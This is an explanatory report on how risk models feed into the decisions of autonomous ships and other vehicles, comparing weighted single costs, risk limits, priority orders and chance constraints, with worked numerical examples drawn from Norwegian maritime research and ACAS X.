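# How Risk Estimates Can Guide Autonomous Decisions Without a Single Cost Function: Options for Ships and Other Autonomous Systems

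## How a risk estimate reaches a decision

Autonomous ships, cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles make choices that a crew, driver or pilot would otherwise make. Designers can give such a system a risk model, which estimates from current conditions how likely hazardous events are and how severe their consequences would be. The estimate has no effect until a designer specifies how the control system uses it. A high value may add a penalty to an option, rule it out, move it down a ranking, or trigger a switch to a safer mode or a call to a human operator. The same estimate can lead to different behaviour depending on which of these uses the designer chooses.

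Much of the research concerns ships, and much of that comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cites European Maritime Safety Agency figures on accidents at sea. A human action was part of the chain of events in 54.2% of the cases that authorities in the EU and the wider European Economic Area investigated from 2015 to 2024. Taking the crew off the bridge may prevent some of these accidents, but it also removes the people who would contain the damage when something goes wrong and decide whether conditions are good enough to go on.

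### High-level and low-level decisions

*Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (2020), by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, describes three layers in a ship's control system. The control execution layer drives the thrusters, rudders and engines. The guidance layer above it handles waypoints and passes reference commands down. The supervisory layer at the top sets and revises the mission plan. The layers work on different timescales. Mission planning covers a whole voyage, path planning and energy management take place over minutes, and feedback loops correct for disturbances many times per second.

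High-level decisions cover route, speed, machinery, control mode and whether to proceed. Low-level steering carries them out. For example, a feedback loop corrects the heading when a gust pushes the bow off course, but whether the ship should be in the strait in that wind is a high-level decision. The boundary between the two levels is not sharp. Collision avoidance is close to it because it involves planning a new path, but that plan may be out of date a minute later.

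A supervisory risk controller is a high-level controller that uses a risk model to choose settings for the controllers below it. The one in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) considers both risk and operating cost. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* notes that remote supervisors remain necessary for safety and liability reasons, even as demand grows for onboard systems to make complex decisions. Utne and colleagues use four levels of autonomy: remote control, operation in which a human consents to each action, operation in which a human steps in only by exception, and a highly autonomous ship. Control of the risk passes from people at the lowest level to the system at the highest. One ship may move between levels during a voyage.

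These decisions need different risk information from what designers and regulators are used to. Yang and Haugen distinguish strategic, operational, instantaneous and emergency decisions and discuss what information each needs, because assessments made for the design phase had shown weaknesses when used in operation. For example, a yearly average risk is a sensible basis for deciding whether to open a ferry service, but it is little help in deciding whether to pass ahead of a particular tanker in fog.

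### From a hazard to an estimate

A hazard is a source of danger, such as a shoal or a ship on a crossing course. A hazardous event, such as a grounding or collision, is the first event in a chain that leads to harm if nothing controls it. Severity is how serious that harm is. Gezer and colleagues grade it on five levels, from negligible (at worst a light contact without damage) to catastrophic (loss of life, loss of the vessel or a large oil spill in the harbour).

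Safety engineers often draw the whole chain as a bow tie, with the causes on the left, the hazardous event at the knot and the possible consequences on the right. Utne and colleagues concentrate on the left side because they want a ship that avoids the event. They also define the event as something early in the chain. In their worked example, it is the loss of a safe distance to an obstacle, which may or may not lead to a collision.

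Before anyone can calculate anything, an analyst has to find out what can go wrong. Their framework does this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and derives constraints to prevent them. Older methods split a system into components and study how each one fails, which is difficult for a ship whose software operates across systems that are physically separate. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. For an unmanned ship with a supervisor ashore, it goes as follows:

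1. Describe the system as a set of controllers, with their responsibilities and the information each one needs. The remote operator plans and supervises the voyage, the guidance system adapts the route, and the execution level runs the machinery. To adapt the route safely, the guidance system needs eight kinds of information, among them the position, type and intentions of nearby obstacles.
2. Name the hazardous event and the constraint that prevents it. Here the constraint is that a zone around the ship, its safety domain, must stay free of obstacles.
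3. Find the unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or act for too long or too short a time. For route updates the analysis yields four: an update that would bring an obstacle into the safety domain, a safe update that the ship then fails to follow, a missing update, and one that comes too late.
4. Write the scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur, and list their causes. The first action alone has seven scenarios. In one, the system takes an iceberg for a cargo ship and expects it to give way. In another, the new route contains a turn too sharp for the ship.

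*Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* (2022) gives some support for starting from STPA. It compared STPA with two other hazard analyses for an underwater vehicle under ice, and found STPA a good basis because it covers interactions between system and software failures. It still recommends the other two as complements, partly because the role of human operators is changing.

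STPA describes hazards in words, but a control system needs numbers, so the second half of the framework turns the scenarios into a Bayesian network. This is a graph of uncertain variables in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences. A table for each variable gives the probability of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. The hazardous event becomes the end node, and the unsafe control actions feed into it. Each scenario becomes a risk influencing factor, such as "obstacle detection time", and the causes become inputs to those factors. The analyst then has to decide where the arrows go. For example, a wrongly classified obstacle is dangerous because the ship will mispredict its movements, so the arrow from classification goes to prediction and not straight to the unsafe action. Traffic density feeds three factors.

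Utne and colleagues stop at the structure and suggested states; their network contains no probabilities. A cut-down version with invented numbers shows what happens once someone fills in the tables. It has four variables: traffic density, the ship's own speed, whether the ship detects an obstacle late, and whether the resulting route update is unsafe. Suppose that traffic is dense 20% of the time and that the probability of late detection is:

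| | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 1% | 5% |
| High speed | 3% | 15% |

Suppose also that an unsafe update follows 2% of late detections and 0.1% of timely ones. At high speed, with no information about traffic, the probability of late detection is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.054. The probability of an unsafe update is then 0.054 × 0.02 + 0.946 × 0.001, or about 2.0 per 1,000 encounters. If the radar then shows dense traffic, the probability of late detection rises to 15%, and the probability of an unsafe update rises to about 3.9 per 1,000. If the ship slows down, the probability of an unsafe update falls back to about 2.0 per 1,000.

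The method can also infer causes from effects, against the direction of the arrows. Suppose the ship has no traffic count but, at high speed, has just detected an obstacle late. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of dense traffic rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.15 / 0.054, or about 56%. If the traffic stays as it is, the estimate for the next encounter becomes 2.8 per 1,000. This kind of inference is the method's main attraction for a ship at sea, which can only partly observe many of the conditions that matter.

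Real networks are larger, and their probability tables grow quickly. A variable with six parents of three states each needs probabilities for 729 combinations. Gezer and colleagues use a function to generate the table, so an expert only has to give each parent a weight and set a variance for the uncertainty, rather than fill in every cell by hand. They did not calibrate their network to accident data, so its values can be used to compare situations but are not accident frequencies.

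The last step is to connect the network to the ship. Designers must decide which inputs the sensors can supply live, which come from records or expert judgement, and how often each one needs updating. Traffic density, for example, needs frequent updates. The reliability of the positioning system could be a fixed value from an earlier verification, or the ship could assess it continuously from signal noise and lost satellite contact, but that requires a more complex model.

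A system can raise an alarm from an estimate of the present risk, but to choose between options it needs an estimate for each one. Utne and colleagues propose simulating the ship and its surroundings under a given set of commands, then taking the risk model's inputs from the simulated voyage. Gezer and colleagues evaluate their network at points along each candidate path, using the ship's heading and predicted arrival time at each point. The calculation for slowing down in dense traffic was a small example of estimating the risk of an option.

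### Model, metric and role

Discussions of risk-aware control often conflate three design choices. The first is how to model the risk, for instance with a Bayesian network, a fault tree or a simulation. The second is the risk metric, the quantity used to express the model's result. The third is how that result is used in the decision. The methods compared here differ in this third choice.

The metric matters more than it might seem. Common ones are the probability of an event, expected economic loss and individual risk of death. Gezer and colleagues use a risk index, a bounded score that rises with probability and severity but is not itself a probability. They give the five severity levels the weights 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and for each hazardous event *h* they compute

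r_h = Σ p(s) · w(s) / 256

where *p(s)* is the probability of severity level *s* and *w(s)* its weight. They then combine the events into one score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 − Π (1 − r_h)

In an invented example, one route carries a 3% chance of a marginal event, meaning cosmetic damage, and another carries a 0.5% chance of a critical one, such as a hull breach. An event is six times less likely on the second route, but that route scores worse on the index, at about 0.0013 against 0.0005 for the first. The index's weights are design parameters, and here one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones. The index also ignores the spread of outcomes and combines events as if they were independent, although the network links them through common causes.

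There is no agreed risk metric for autonomous systems. Utne (2025) argues in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* that a suitable metric would have to combine information about place and time, cover both instantaneous and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) report field trials suggesting that the choice of metric can change a vessel's planned path.

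Even after the risk model and metric are fixed, the estimate's role in the decision must still be chosen. Suppose four ships all estimate 3.9 unsafe updates per 1,000 encounters. The first adds a weighted version of this estimate to the cost of time and fuel, and continues because a delay would increase the total cost more. The second has a limit of 3 per 1,000 and must find another option. The third looks for the lowest-risk option before it considers time. The fourth calls its operator. A poor decision by any of them could come from inaccurate probabilities, a metric that ignores severity, or the role given to the estimate, and these problems need different remedies. For example, better accident data will not correct a cost function that treats a collision as equivalent to ten minutes of delay.

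### Four uses of a risk model

Thieme, Rokseth and Utne (2021), in *Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making*, sorted the ways in which a risk model can connect to a control system. Their article covers vehicles in the air, on land and under water as well as ships, though its case study is a controller that holds an offshore supply vessel in position. They identify four uses:

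1. The risk model makes the decision directly.
2. Its output feeds a decision-making or optimisation algorithm.
3. Its output acts as a constraint on such an algorithm, or changes the constraints already there.
4. Its output informs a map or other representation of the environment, which a path planner then uses.

This classification is based on where the risk estimate enters the software. It only partly determines how heavily risk is weighed against other aims, so its categories do not correspond one to one with the methods for weighing risk.

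| Method | What the risk estimate does | Closest use in the 2021 classification |
|---|---|---|
| Single cost | Adds a weighted term to time, fuel and other aims | Feeding an optimiser |
| Risk limit | Excludes options above a maximum | Constraint |
| Priority order | Ranks options before lower aims count | Feeding a decision algorithm |
| Rules and formal specifications | Can change what a rule requires, such as a clearance or a speed | Changing constraints |
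| Change of mode or handover | Triggers a fallback or a call to a human | Deciding directly |

A single cost and a priority order are in the same category, although they can treat the same option very differently. A single cost lets a large enough time saving outweigh any finite increase in risk, whereas a priority order lets time decide only between options with equal or nearly equal risk.

Maps have no row of their own because a map is a way of delivering the estimate, and what happens next depends on the planner. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) describes a planner for surface vessels that uses probabilistic risk maps and has three modes, which minimise path length, risk, or a combination of the two. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) also starts from a risk map, but its planner for road vehicles first finds the trajectory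 with the lowest overall risk and then runs a second stage of optimisation, which is much closer to a priority order than to a weighted sum.

Designers can also combine these uses. The planner of Gezer and colleagues includes accumulated risk in the cost of a path and also rejects any stretch where the risk index exceeds a limit. Formal specifications can also help verify the control system, which is separate from all four uses. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* uses a Bayesian network derived from STPA to support the ship's decisions, and temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, to verify the control system against safety and performance requirements.

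### One vessel, four options

This report applies every method to the same small example. An unmanned coastal vessel, with a supervisor in a control centre ashore, is about to start a short transit. Its planning system has found four options. In options A, B and C, the vessel leaves now, each with a different combination of route and speed. In option D, it waits for better conditions, and the transit time includes the wait.

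| Option | Transit time | Probability of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 20 in 100,000 |
| B | 55 minutes | 8 in 100,000 |
| C | 60 minutes | 2 in 100,000 |
| D (wait for better conditions) | 180 minutes | 1 in 100,000 |

The vessel is invented and the figures are illustrative. The metric is the probability of a serious accident over the whole transit. "Serious" means the same thing in all four rows, so the comparison does not depend on differences in severity. The example treats the probabilities as exact for now, which they could not be in a real risk model.

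No option is both faster and safer than another. Going from A to B adds 15 minutes and lowers the risk by 12 accidents per 100,000 transits. Going from B to C adds another five minutes and lowers it by 6 more, while going from C to D adds two hours and lowers it by 1. Many people will feel that some of these steps are clearly worth taking and others are not, but that judgement depends on how much a minute of delay matters, how much risk is too much, and whether saving time can ever justify more risk, none of which are in the risk model.

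## Risk as one term in a single cost

The most direct way to supply the missing judgement is to put a price on risk in minutes. The ship converts the risk of each option into minutes, adds the transit time and takes the option with the lowest total. For the coastal vessel, the cost of an option is

J = t + w · r

where *t* is the transit time in minutes, *r* is the probability of a serious accident in units of 1 in 100,000, and *w* is the number of minutes the owner would give up to remove one such unit. Three values of *w* give these costs:

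| Option | w = 0.5 | w = 5 | w = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **50** | 140 | 3,040 |
| B | 59 | 95 | 1,255 |
| C | 61 | **70** | 360 |
| D | 180.5 | 185 | **330** |

A has the lowest total cost at any weight below 1.11 minutes per unit of risk, because going from A to C adds 20 minutes and removes 18 units of risk. C has the lowest total cost at weights from 1.11 to 120, and D has the lowest above 120, so no weight selects B.

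The weight also sets how much delay counts as equal to one serious accident. At 1.11 minutes per unit, an accident is as bad as 111,000 minutes (77 days) of delay, and at 120 it is as bad as almost 23 years. An owner whose figure lies between those two should choose C, so a rough weight is good enough here.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for the method comes from expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between risky options meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility:

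- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Continuity.** Given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- **Independence.** Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options does not change which of them is better.

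For the vessel, let *V* be the harm of a serious accident, measured in minutes. The cost of a transit is t without an accident and t + V with one. If the probability of an accident is p, the expected cost is (1 − p)t + p(t + V), which simplifies to t + pV. This is the formula above, with V = 100,000w.

In addition to the theorem's assumptions, this simple sum assumes that every minute of delay matters equally and that an accident is no worse on a late ship than on a punctual one. If the vessel has to catch a tide, the designer can replace *t* with a curve that jumps when the tide turns, and the result is still one number.

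Inconsistent trade-offs waste time and add avoidable risk. Suppose one ship in a fleet accepts a 10-minute delay to remove 1 unit of risk, while another refuses a 2-minute delay that would remove 4. If the first ship skipped its delay and the second accepted its own, the fleet would save 8 minutes and remove 3 more units of risk. Using the same weight for risk on every ship prevents this.

Most of the disagreement is about continuity. For a ship, this condition means that some chance of a serious accident is small enough to accept for the sake of arriving on time. People who drive to work seem to accept such a chance. Anyone who holds that no added risk, however small, is acceptable to save time rejects the condition, and no finite weight on risk can represent that view.

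*Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Trondheim, observes that existing ship control systems optimise efficiency and cost well but often cannot assess safety. A crew considers safety together with efficiency and cost, and a controller with a risk term can do something similar.

### Choosing machinery, control mode and speed

Johansen and Utne's controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* weighs operating cost against the risk estimate from a Bayesian network based on an STPA. In the case study, the controller chose the best combination of active machinery system, control mode and speed as conditions changed along a route.

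Choosing the settings together makes sense because they affect the same hazards. Running an extra engine burns more fuel but makes a blackout less likely. A lower speed leaves more time to react but lengthens the voyage. Separate controllers for engine and speed might burn extra fuel and lengthen the voyage to guard against a danger that one measure would have covered.

*Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023) describes a different controller from the same university. It deals with drifting groundings, in which a ship loses power and wind or current carries it ashore. The controller's cost function combines fuel use, deviation from the planned arrival time, and grounding risk, which is the probability of grounding multiplied by the cost of one grounding. That probability depends on how likely the ship is to lose propulsion and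 whether it can restore power before it reaches the shore.

Some invented figures show how such a cost leads to a decision. Suppose a grounding costs €5 million and running a second engine costs €60 an hour. The ship has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing propulsion in the next hour on one engine, and a 1 in 100,000 chance on two. Close to a shore with the wind blowing towards it, 30% of restarts would come too late to prevent a grounding, compared with 1% far out.

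| Position | Expected grounding cost per hour, one engine | Expected grounding cost per hour, two engines |
|---|---|---|
| Close to shore | €300 | €15 |
| Far out | €10 | €0.50 |

Near the shore, the second engine saves €285 an hour in expected loss, so it is worth the €60. Far from shore it saves €9.50, so the ship should shut it down. The decision changes because a grounding is less likely far from shore, though it would cost the same in both places.

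The actual controller also changes the route. When a new obstacle blocks the planned path, the controller generates an alternative route on each side of the obstacle. It then adjusts the waypoints of each alternative and assigns a machinery mode to each segment. A ship simulator predicts the voyage, and the risk model estimates the grounding probability at regular intervals, for instance every 30 seconds over the next hour. Particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far, searches for the lowest total cost. The ship can therefore achieve the same safety by staying farther from land or by running more reliable machinery, whichever adds less to the total cost.

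### Turning a hazard analysis into a cost function

Both of these controllers have a risk model that produces probabilities. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, by Blindheim and colleagues, does without one. It turns the verbal results of an STPA directly into terms of a cost function, using 13 steps. The example concerns a ship that must avoid running aground, and the procedure goes roughly as follows:

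1. **Find the quantities.** The analyst picks out everything measurable in the safety constraints, such as the ship's predicted trajectory, its distance to shallow water and the wind.
2. **Write inequalities.** One requires the distance to the nearest grounding obstacle to exceed a minimum separation. Another adds a safety margin, so that a temporary loss of propulsion does not put the ship aground. The third brings in wind that blows towards the obstacle.
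3. **Rank them.** Each inequality receives a risk priority number, the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The basic separation scores 9 × 4 × 3 = 108, the extra margin 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and the wind condition 9 × 6 × 4 = 216.
4. **Turn each into a penalty.** If *s* is the amount by which the ship satisfies an inequality, the penalty is μe^(−ζs), which rises steeply as the ship gets close to the boundary. Higher priority numbers suggest larger values of the coefficients μ and ζ.
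5. **Add and tune.** The penalties join the terms for following the path, keeping to the speed and sparing the machinery. The designer then adjusts the coefficients in simulation until the ship behaves acceptably.

The control system uses model predictive control. It predicts the ship's movement over the next 20 minutes, finds the lowest-cost sequence of commands, carries out the first command and then plans again.

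Blindheim and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a nine-square-kilometre area south of the island of Giske in Norway. The planned path cut across the safety margin around an island. The first penalty made the ship leave the path and go around the margin. The second pushed it farther out, although the researchers note that a different ζ in the first penalty would have done the same. With only the wind penalty active, the trajectory ran across an obstacle on the upwind side, so each term covers only part of the hazard.

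The optimiser uses the penalties to steer the ship, but their sum does not measure risk. As written in the paper, the formula gives a larger wind penalty in a calm than in a strong onshore wind. The penalty still works because it changes with distance from shore only when the wind is onshore, and the optimiser can then lower it by moving the ship away. A supervisor who read the total as a risk level could therefore misjudge the danger.

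The designers made the separation distance a penalty rather than a hard constraint so that the optimiser would not run out of permitted solutions, and so that a more complete system could run the ship aground on purpose if the alternative were worse, such as losing the vessel.

### What happens when the weight changes

*Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* measured the effect of the weight directly. Kaya and colleagues used a planner that grows a tree of randomly sampled points from the start to the goal and reconnects branches whenever it finds a cheaper link. The cost of a path is

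J = αD + (1 − α)βB

where *D* is its length, *B* is the risk term from a Bayesian network for collision and grounding, and β brings the two to a comparable scale. At α = 1 only distance counts, and at α = 0 only risk does. The researchers ran 50 simulated trials at each of five weights.

| Weight on distance (α) | Mean path length | Mean event probability | Highest event probability |
|---|---|---|---|
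| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.4985 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 | 0.4985 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 | 0.5115 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.5115 |

The averages move as the theory predicts, and each unit of distance saved adds much more risk as the path gets shorter. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens the mean path by 23.5 units and adds 0.041 to the mean probability. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 shortens it by only 2.4 units and adds 0.060, about 14 times as much risk per unit of distance saved.

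The maximum probabilities in the last column are more worrying. At a weight of 0.3, the highest value was almost 50%, nearly the same as at 0.9, even though the mean was about 4% and the path was on average 17% shorter. The paper describes the probability as cumulative along the path in one place and as an average in another, and it does not specify whether the maximum refers to whole trials or to single points on a path. On either reading, a weight that looks cautious on average still produced some very dangerous results. Part of the reason may be the planner's random sampling, which can produce different paths from the same starting conditions and does not guarantee the lowest-cost one.

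### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has brought a cost-based method into an international standard. ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its main version is a successor to TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the decision rules of TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, they wrote a probabilistic model of how an encounter may develop, assigned costs to the possible events, and used a computer to derive the rules.

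A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, has a very high cost. Issuing an alert and reversing an earlier instruction each have a small cost, because needless or contradictory alerts disrupt traffic and make pilots distrust the system. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of an encounter to calculate the expected cost of every possible instruction in every modelled situation. The onboard system stores the results in a table and looks them up in flight. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published performance standards for the successor to TCAS II in 2018.

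ACAS X is good evidence that a single cost can support a safety-critical system, but its task is narrower than that of a ship's supervisory controller. It deals with one kind of accident over a short period and chooses from a small set of instructions. The ship's controller has to weigh several kinds of harm against fuel and time over hours.

### Where the weights come from

Critics of the single cost often object first to its weights. If the cost is in money, someone has to put a price on deaths and oil spills, which Blindheim and colleagues note is ethically difficult. If it is in abstract units, the weights may have no clear meaning.

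One reply is that every method requires a judgement about how much safety is worth, and a weight at least makes that judgement explicit enough for others to dispute. Another is that designers can judge the weights by the behaviour they produce. The ACAS X developers, for example, ran the logic through large sets of simulated encounters, looked at the collision risk and the number of alerts, and changed the costs until the balance was acceptable. This avoids putting a value on a life directly, but designers still have to judge which cases to test and what balance is acceptable.

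A third possibility is to infer weights from what crews do. Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, tried this with about 14.3 million position reports from 523 vessels in the US Arctic between 2010 and 2019. They assumed that crews choose speeds that roughly minimise a cost, and searched for the weights under which the recorded speeds came closest to doing so. The cost has terms for departing from the speed typical of such a vessel in such conditions, for the risk to whales and for the risk from ice. The weight on the first term is fixed, so the estimates show how the remaining weight divides between whales and ice, but not how much time a crew would give up for safety.

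The results give reason for caution about inferred weights. The weights for tugs (0.52 on whales and 0.48 on ice) and cargo ships (0.23 and 0.77) are plausible enough, but practically all the weight fell on ice for fishing vessels and on whales for tankers. The weights also depended on how steeply the researchers assumed underwater noise rises with speed. With an exponent of 1, nearly all the weight fell on whales, and with an exponent of 3, nearly all of it fell on ice. Pant and colleagues chose 2, which fitted best and gave the most plausible pattern. At least half of the speeds in the data were zero, so many of the records may be of little use for inferring how a crew under way chooses its speed.

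Even with better data, weights fitted to observed behaviour would reflect commercial pressure, habit and mistakes. They would give an autonomous ship the same tolerance for risk as existing crews, whether or not that tolerance is a good one.

### Saved time that pays for danger

If B and C are closed to the coastal vessel with a weight of 5, leaving by A costs 140 and waiting costs 185, so the vessel takes the most dangerous route. A longer queue would make it accept even more danger. If the wait grew from three hours to ten, waiting would cost 605, and the vessel would prefer a 40-minute transit at any risk below 113 in 100,000, more than five times the risk of A.

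Defenders can answer that this trade follows the weight the owner chose, since saving 560 minutes for 112 extra units of risk is 5 minutes per unit, and that if the trade seems reckless, the weight was too low. Some designers would rather increase the weight as risk rises, so that the tenth unit counts for more than the first. Expected utility theory does not support this, because expected utility is linear in probability. Reducing the probability of the same accident by 1 in 100,000 is worth the same whatever the starting probability. The steep penalties of Blindheim and colleagues do not conflict with this, since they apply to distance, and the probability of grounding may itself rise steeply near the shore.

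Keeping risk as a cost also helps when every available manoeuvre is dangerous, because a cost still identifies the least bad one, whereas a limit only separates acceptable manoeuvres from unacceptable ones. Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen make this argument in *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC*, which describes a collision avoidance system that simulates a finite set of course and speed changes and scores each one for collision probability, breaches of the traffic rules and departure from the planned course. They considered limiting collision risk instead, but also thought any limit would be arbitrary, because their probability estimate assumes that both ships hold a straight course and ignores the other ship's efforts to avoid a collision. They concede that the lowest-cost manoeuvre may still end in a collision, and that such cases need separate handling.

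### Tuning for every situation

Even a designer who is sure about the value of safety has to find coefficients that work in narrow straits, open water and heavy traffic. Blindheim and colleagues found that the priority numbers gave only starting values and that each application needed its own tuning. The doctoral thesis *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* (2022) took a later version of Tengesdal and colleagues' method to full-scale experiments, and it calls tuning for a large variety of situations "highly non-trivial".

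Part of the difficulty is that weights often do more than express preferences. The system of Tengesdal and colleagues penalizes a turn to port more than a turn to starboard because this makes it easier for the algorithm to follow the traffic rules, not because port turns are worse in themselves. Such a coefficient may need changing whenever the geography or the traffic changes.

A weight with a real unit should transfer better between situations. The cost of a grounding in euros does not depend on which strait the ship is in, and in the engine example, behavior changed near the shore without a new weight. However, the risk model must supply accurate probabilities both near the shore and away from it. Abstract penalties do not require this accuracy, but they need more tuning.

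### Short dangerous stretches

Averaging risk along a path can hide a brief danger. Suppose a ship passes ten points, nine of them safe and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. The average risk is 1 in 10,000 per point. A detour that adds ten more safe points halves the average, but the chance of an accident on the voyage is still 1 in 1,000. A planner that minimises the average would therefore favour lengthening the route through safe water.

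Minimising the total risk removes this error. The grounding model in *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* adds the probabilities for successive intervals, counting at most one grounding in the period. Tengesdal and colleagues also sum collision costs over time, giving less weight to later collisions. Their sum treats the time steps as independent, which tends to overstate the risk. The earlier version of their method scored each manoeuvre by its worst moment, which catches a short peak in risk but does not account for how long the danger lasts.

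A correct total is still the same for a brief peak in risk and a long, low exposure if the probability of an accident is the same. Under expected utility theory, the two are equal if the harm is also the same. But a designer may have good reason to avoid the peak, because if the estimate is wrong there, the ship or its supervisor has very little time to put things right.

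## Risk as a limit that options must meet

A designer who does not want saved time to pay for danger can set a maximum for the risk and let time decide only among the options below it. For the coastal vessel, the problem becomes

minimise t, subject to r ≤ R

where *t* and *r* are the transit time and the risk as before, and *R* is the risk limit in the same units as *r*. With a limit of 10, A is out because its risk is 20, and B, which no weight could select, is the fastest of the three options that remain.

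| Risk limit R | Option chosen |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | A |
| 8 to just under 20 | B |
| 2 to just under 8 | C |
| 1 to just under 2 | D |
| Below 1 | None |

If B and C are closed, a vessel with a risk limit of 10 waits for three hours, and it would also wait for ten hours. With a risk weight of 5 instead of a limit, it left by A. The drawback of a limit is that it doesn't favor safer options among those that meet it. C takes only five minutes longer than B and has a quarter of the risk, but the vessel still chooses B because B meets the limit and is faster.

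*Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives a practical reason for using a limit. An underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor gets better data when it flies lower, but is also more likely to crash. Its operators would struggle to express the value of a scientific discovery and the loss of the vehicle on one scale. They can more easily say what probability of losing the vehicle they would accept.

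Limits also let a user set an acceptable risk for each kind of failure without deciding how bad one kind is relative to another. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for small passenger aircraft. In its example, the passengers accept a 1% chance of missing the planned stages of the flight, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

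### Turning a probability into a distance

A chance constraint requires the probability of an unwanted outcome to stay below a stated value. Blackmore, Ono and Williams, in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, applied this idea to vehicles planning paths around obstacles. Earlier methods assumed that errors stay within known bounds. If a ship's position error could never exceed 50 m, a path planned 50 m from a shoal would carry no risk of grounding. Gusts, currents and sensor errors rarely have such a bound, so some probability of grounding remains at any distance.

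Planners usually convert the probability into a safety margin. Suppose a ship passes a shoal with a straight edge, and its position error at right angles to that edge follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the planned path runs at a distance *m* from the edge, the ship crosses the edge only when the error towards the shoal is larger than *m*. Errors in the other direction do no harm, so the limit is one-sided. For a limit of δ, the ship needs

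m = σ · z(δ)

where *z(δ)* is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. The planner then moves the edge of the shoal outwards by *m* and plans an ordinary path around the enlarged shoal.

With a standard deviation of 20 m, the margins are as follows. The last column drops the assumption that the error is Gaussian.

| Limit on crossing the edge | z(δ) | Margin, Gaussian error | Margin, any distribution |
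|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 47 m | 199 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 62 m | 632 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 85 m | 6,325 m |

Under the Gaussian assumption, making the limit a hundred times stricter adds only about 23 m, because the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size increases. Real position errors may not be Gaussian. For example, a satellite receiver may be accurate to a few metres on most days but wrong by hundreds of metres when something interferes with its signal.

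The last column uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) uses this inequality to bound the risk of hitting an obstacle. A ship that had to keep a margin of 6 km could not enter most harbours, so such a strict limit is only practical if the designer knows more about the errors than their variance. A compromise is to require that the limit hold for every distribution in a chosen set, as *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) does.

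The margin also depends on how far ahead the ship plans. If independent disturbances add up, the standard deviation of the ship's position grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the drift in each step has a standard deviation of 10 m, the total is 20 m after four steps and 40 m after sixteen. The margin for a risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore doubles from 62 m to 124 m. New position measurements reduce the margin, which is one reason to keep replanning.

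### Sharing one limit over a voyage

An operator usually cares about the whole voyage, but the margin formula deals with one place at one time. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, connects the two. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_N) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_N)

The planner can therefore give each leg of the voyage an allowance. If each leg stays within its allowance, and the allowances add up to no more than the voyage limit, the voyage meets the limit. With five legs and a limit of 10 in 100,000, each leg could have an allowance of 2 in 100,000.

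The method is conservative because the sum counts a voyage more than once if it would go wrong on several legs. Ono and colleagues note that the bound is exact if no two failures can happen together, but that the true probability is only one *N*th of the limit if all *N* failures always happen together. They expect most practical problems to be nearer the first extreme. If the failures are independent, the overestimate is tiny. With a limit of 1%, the true probability would be at least 0.995%.

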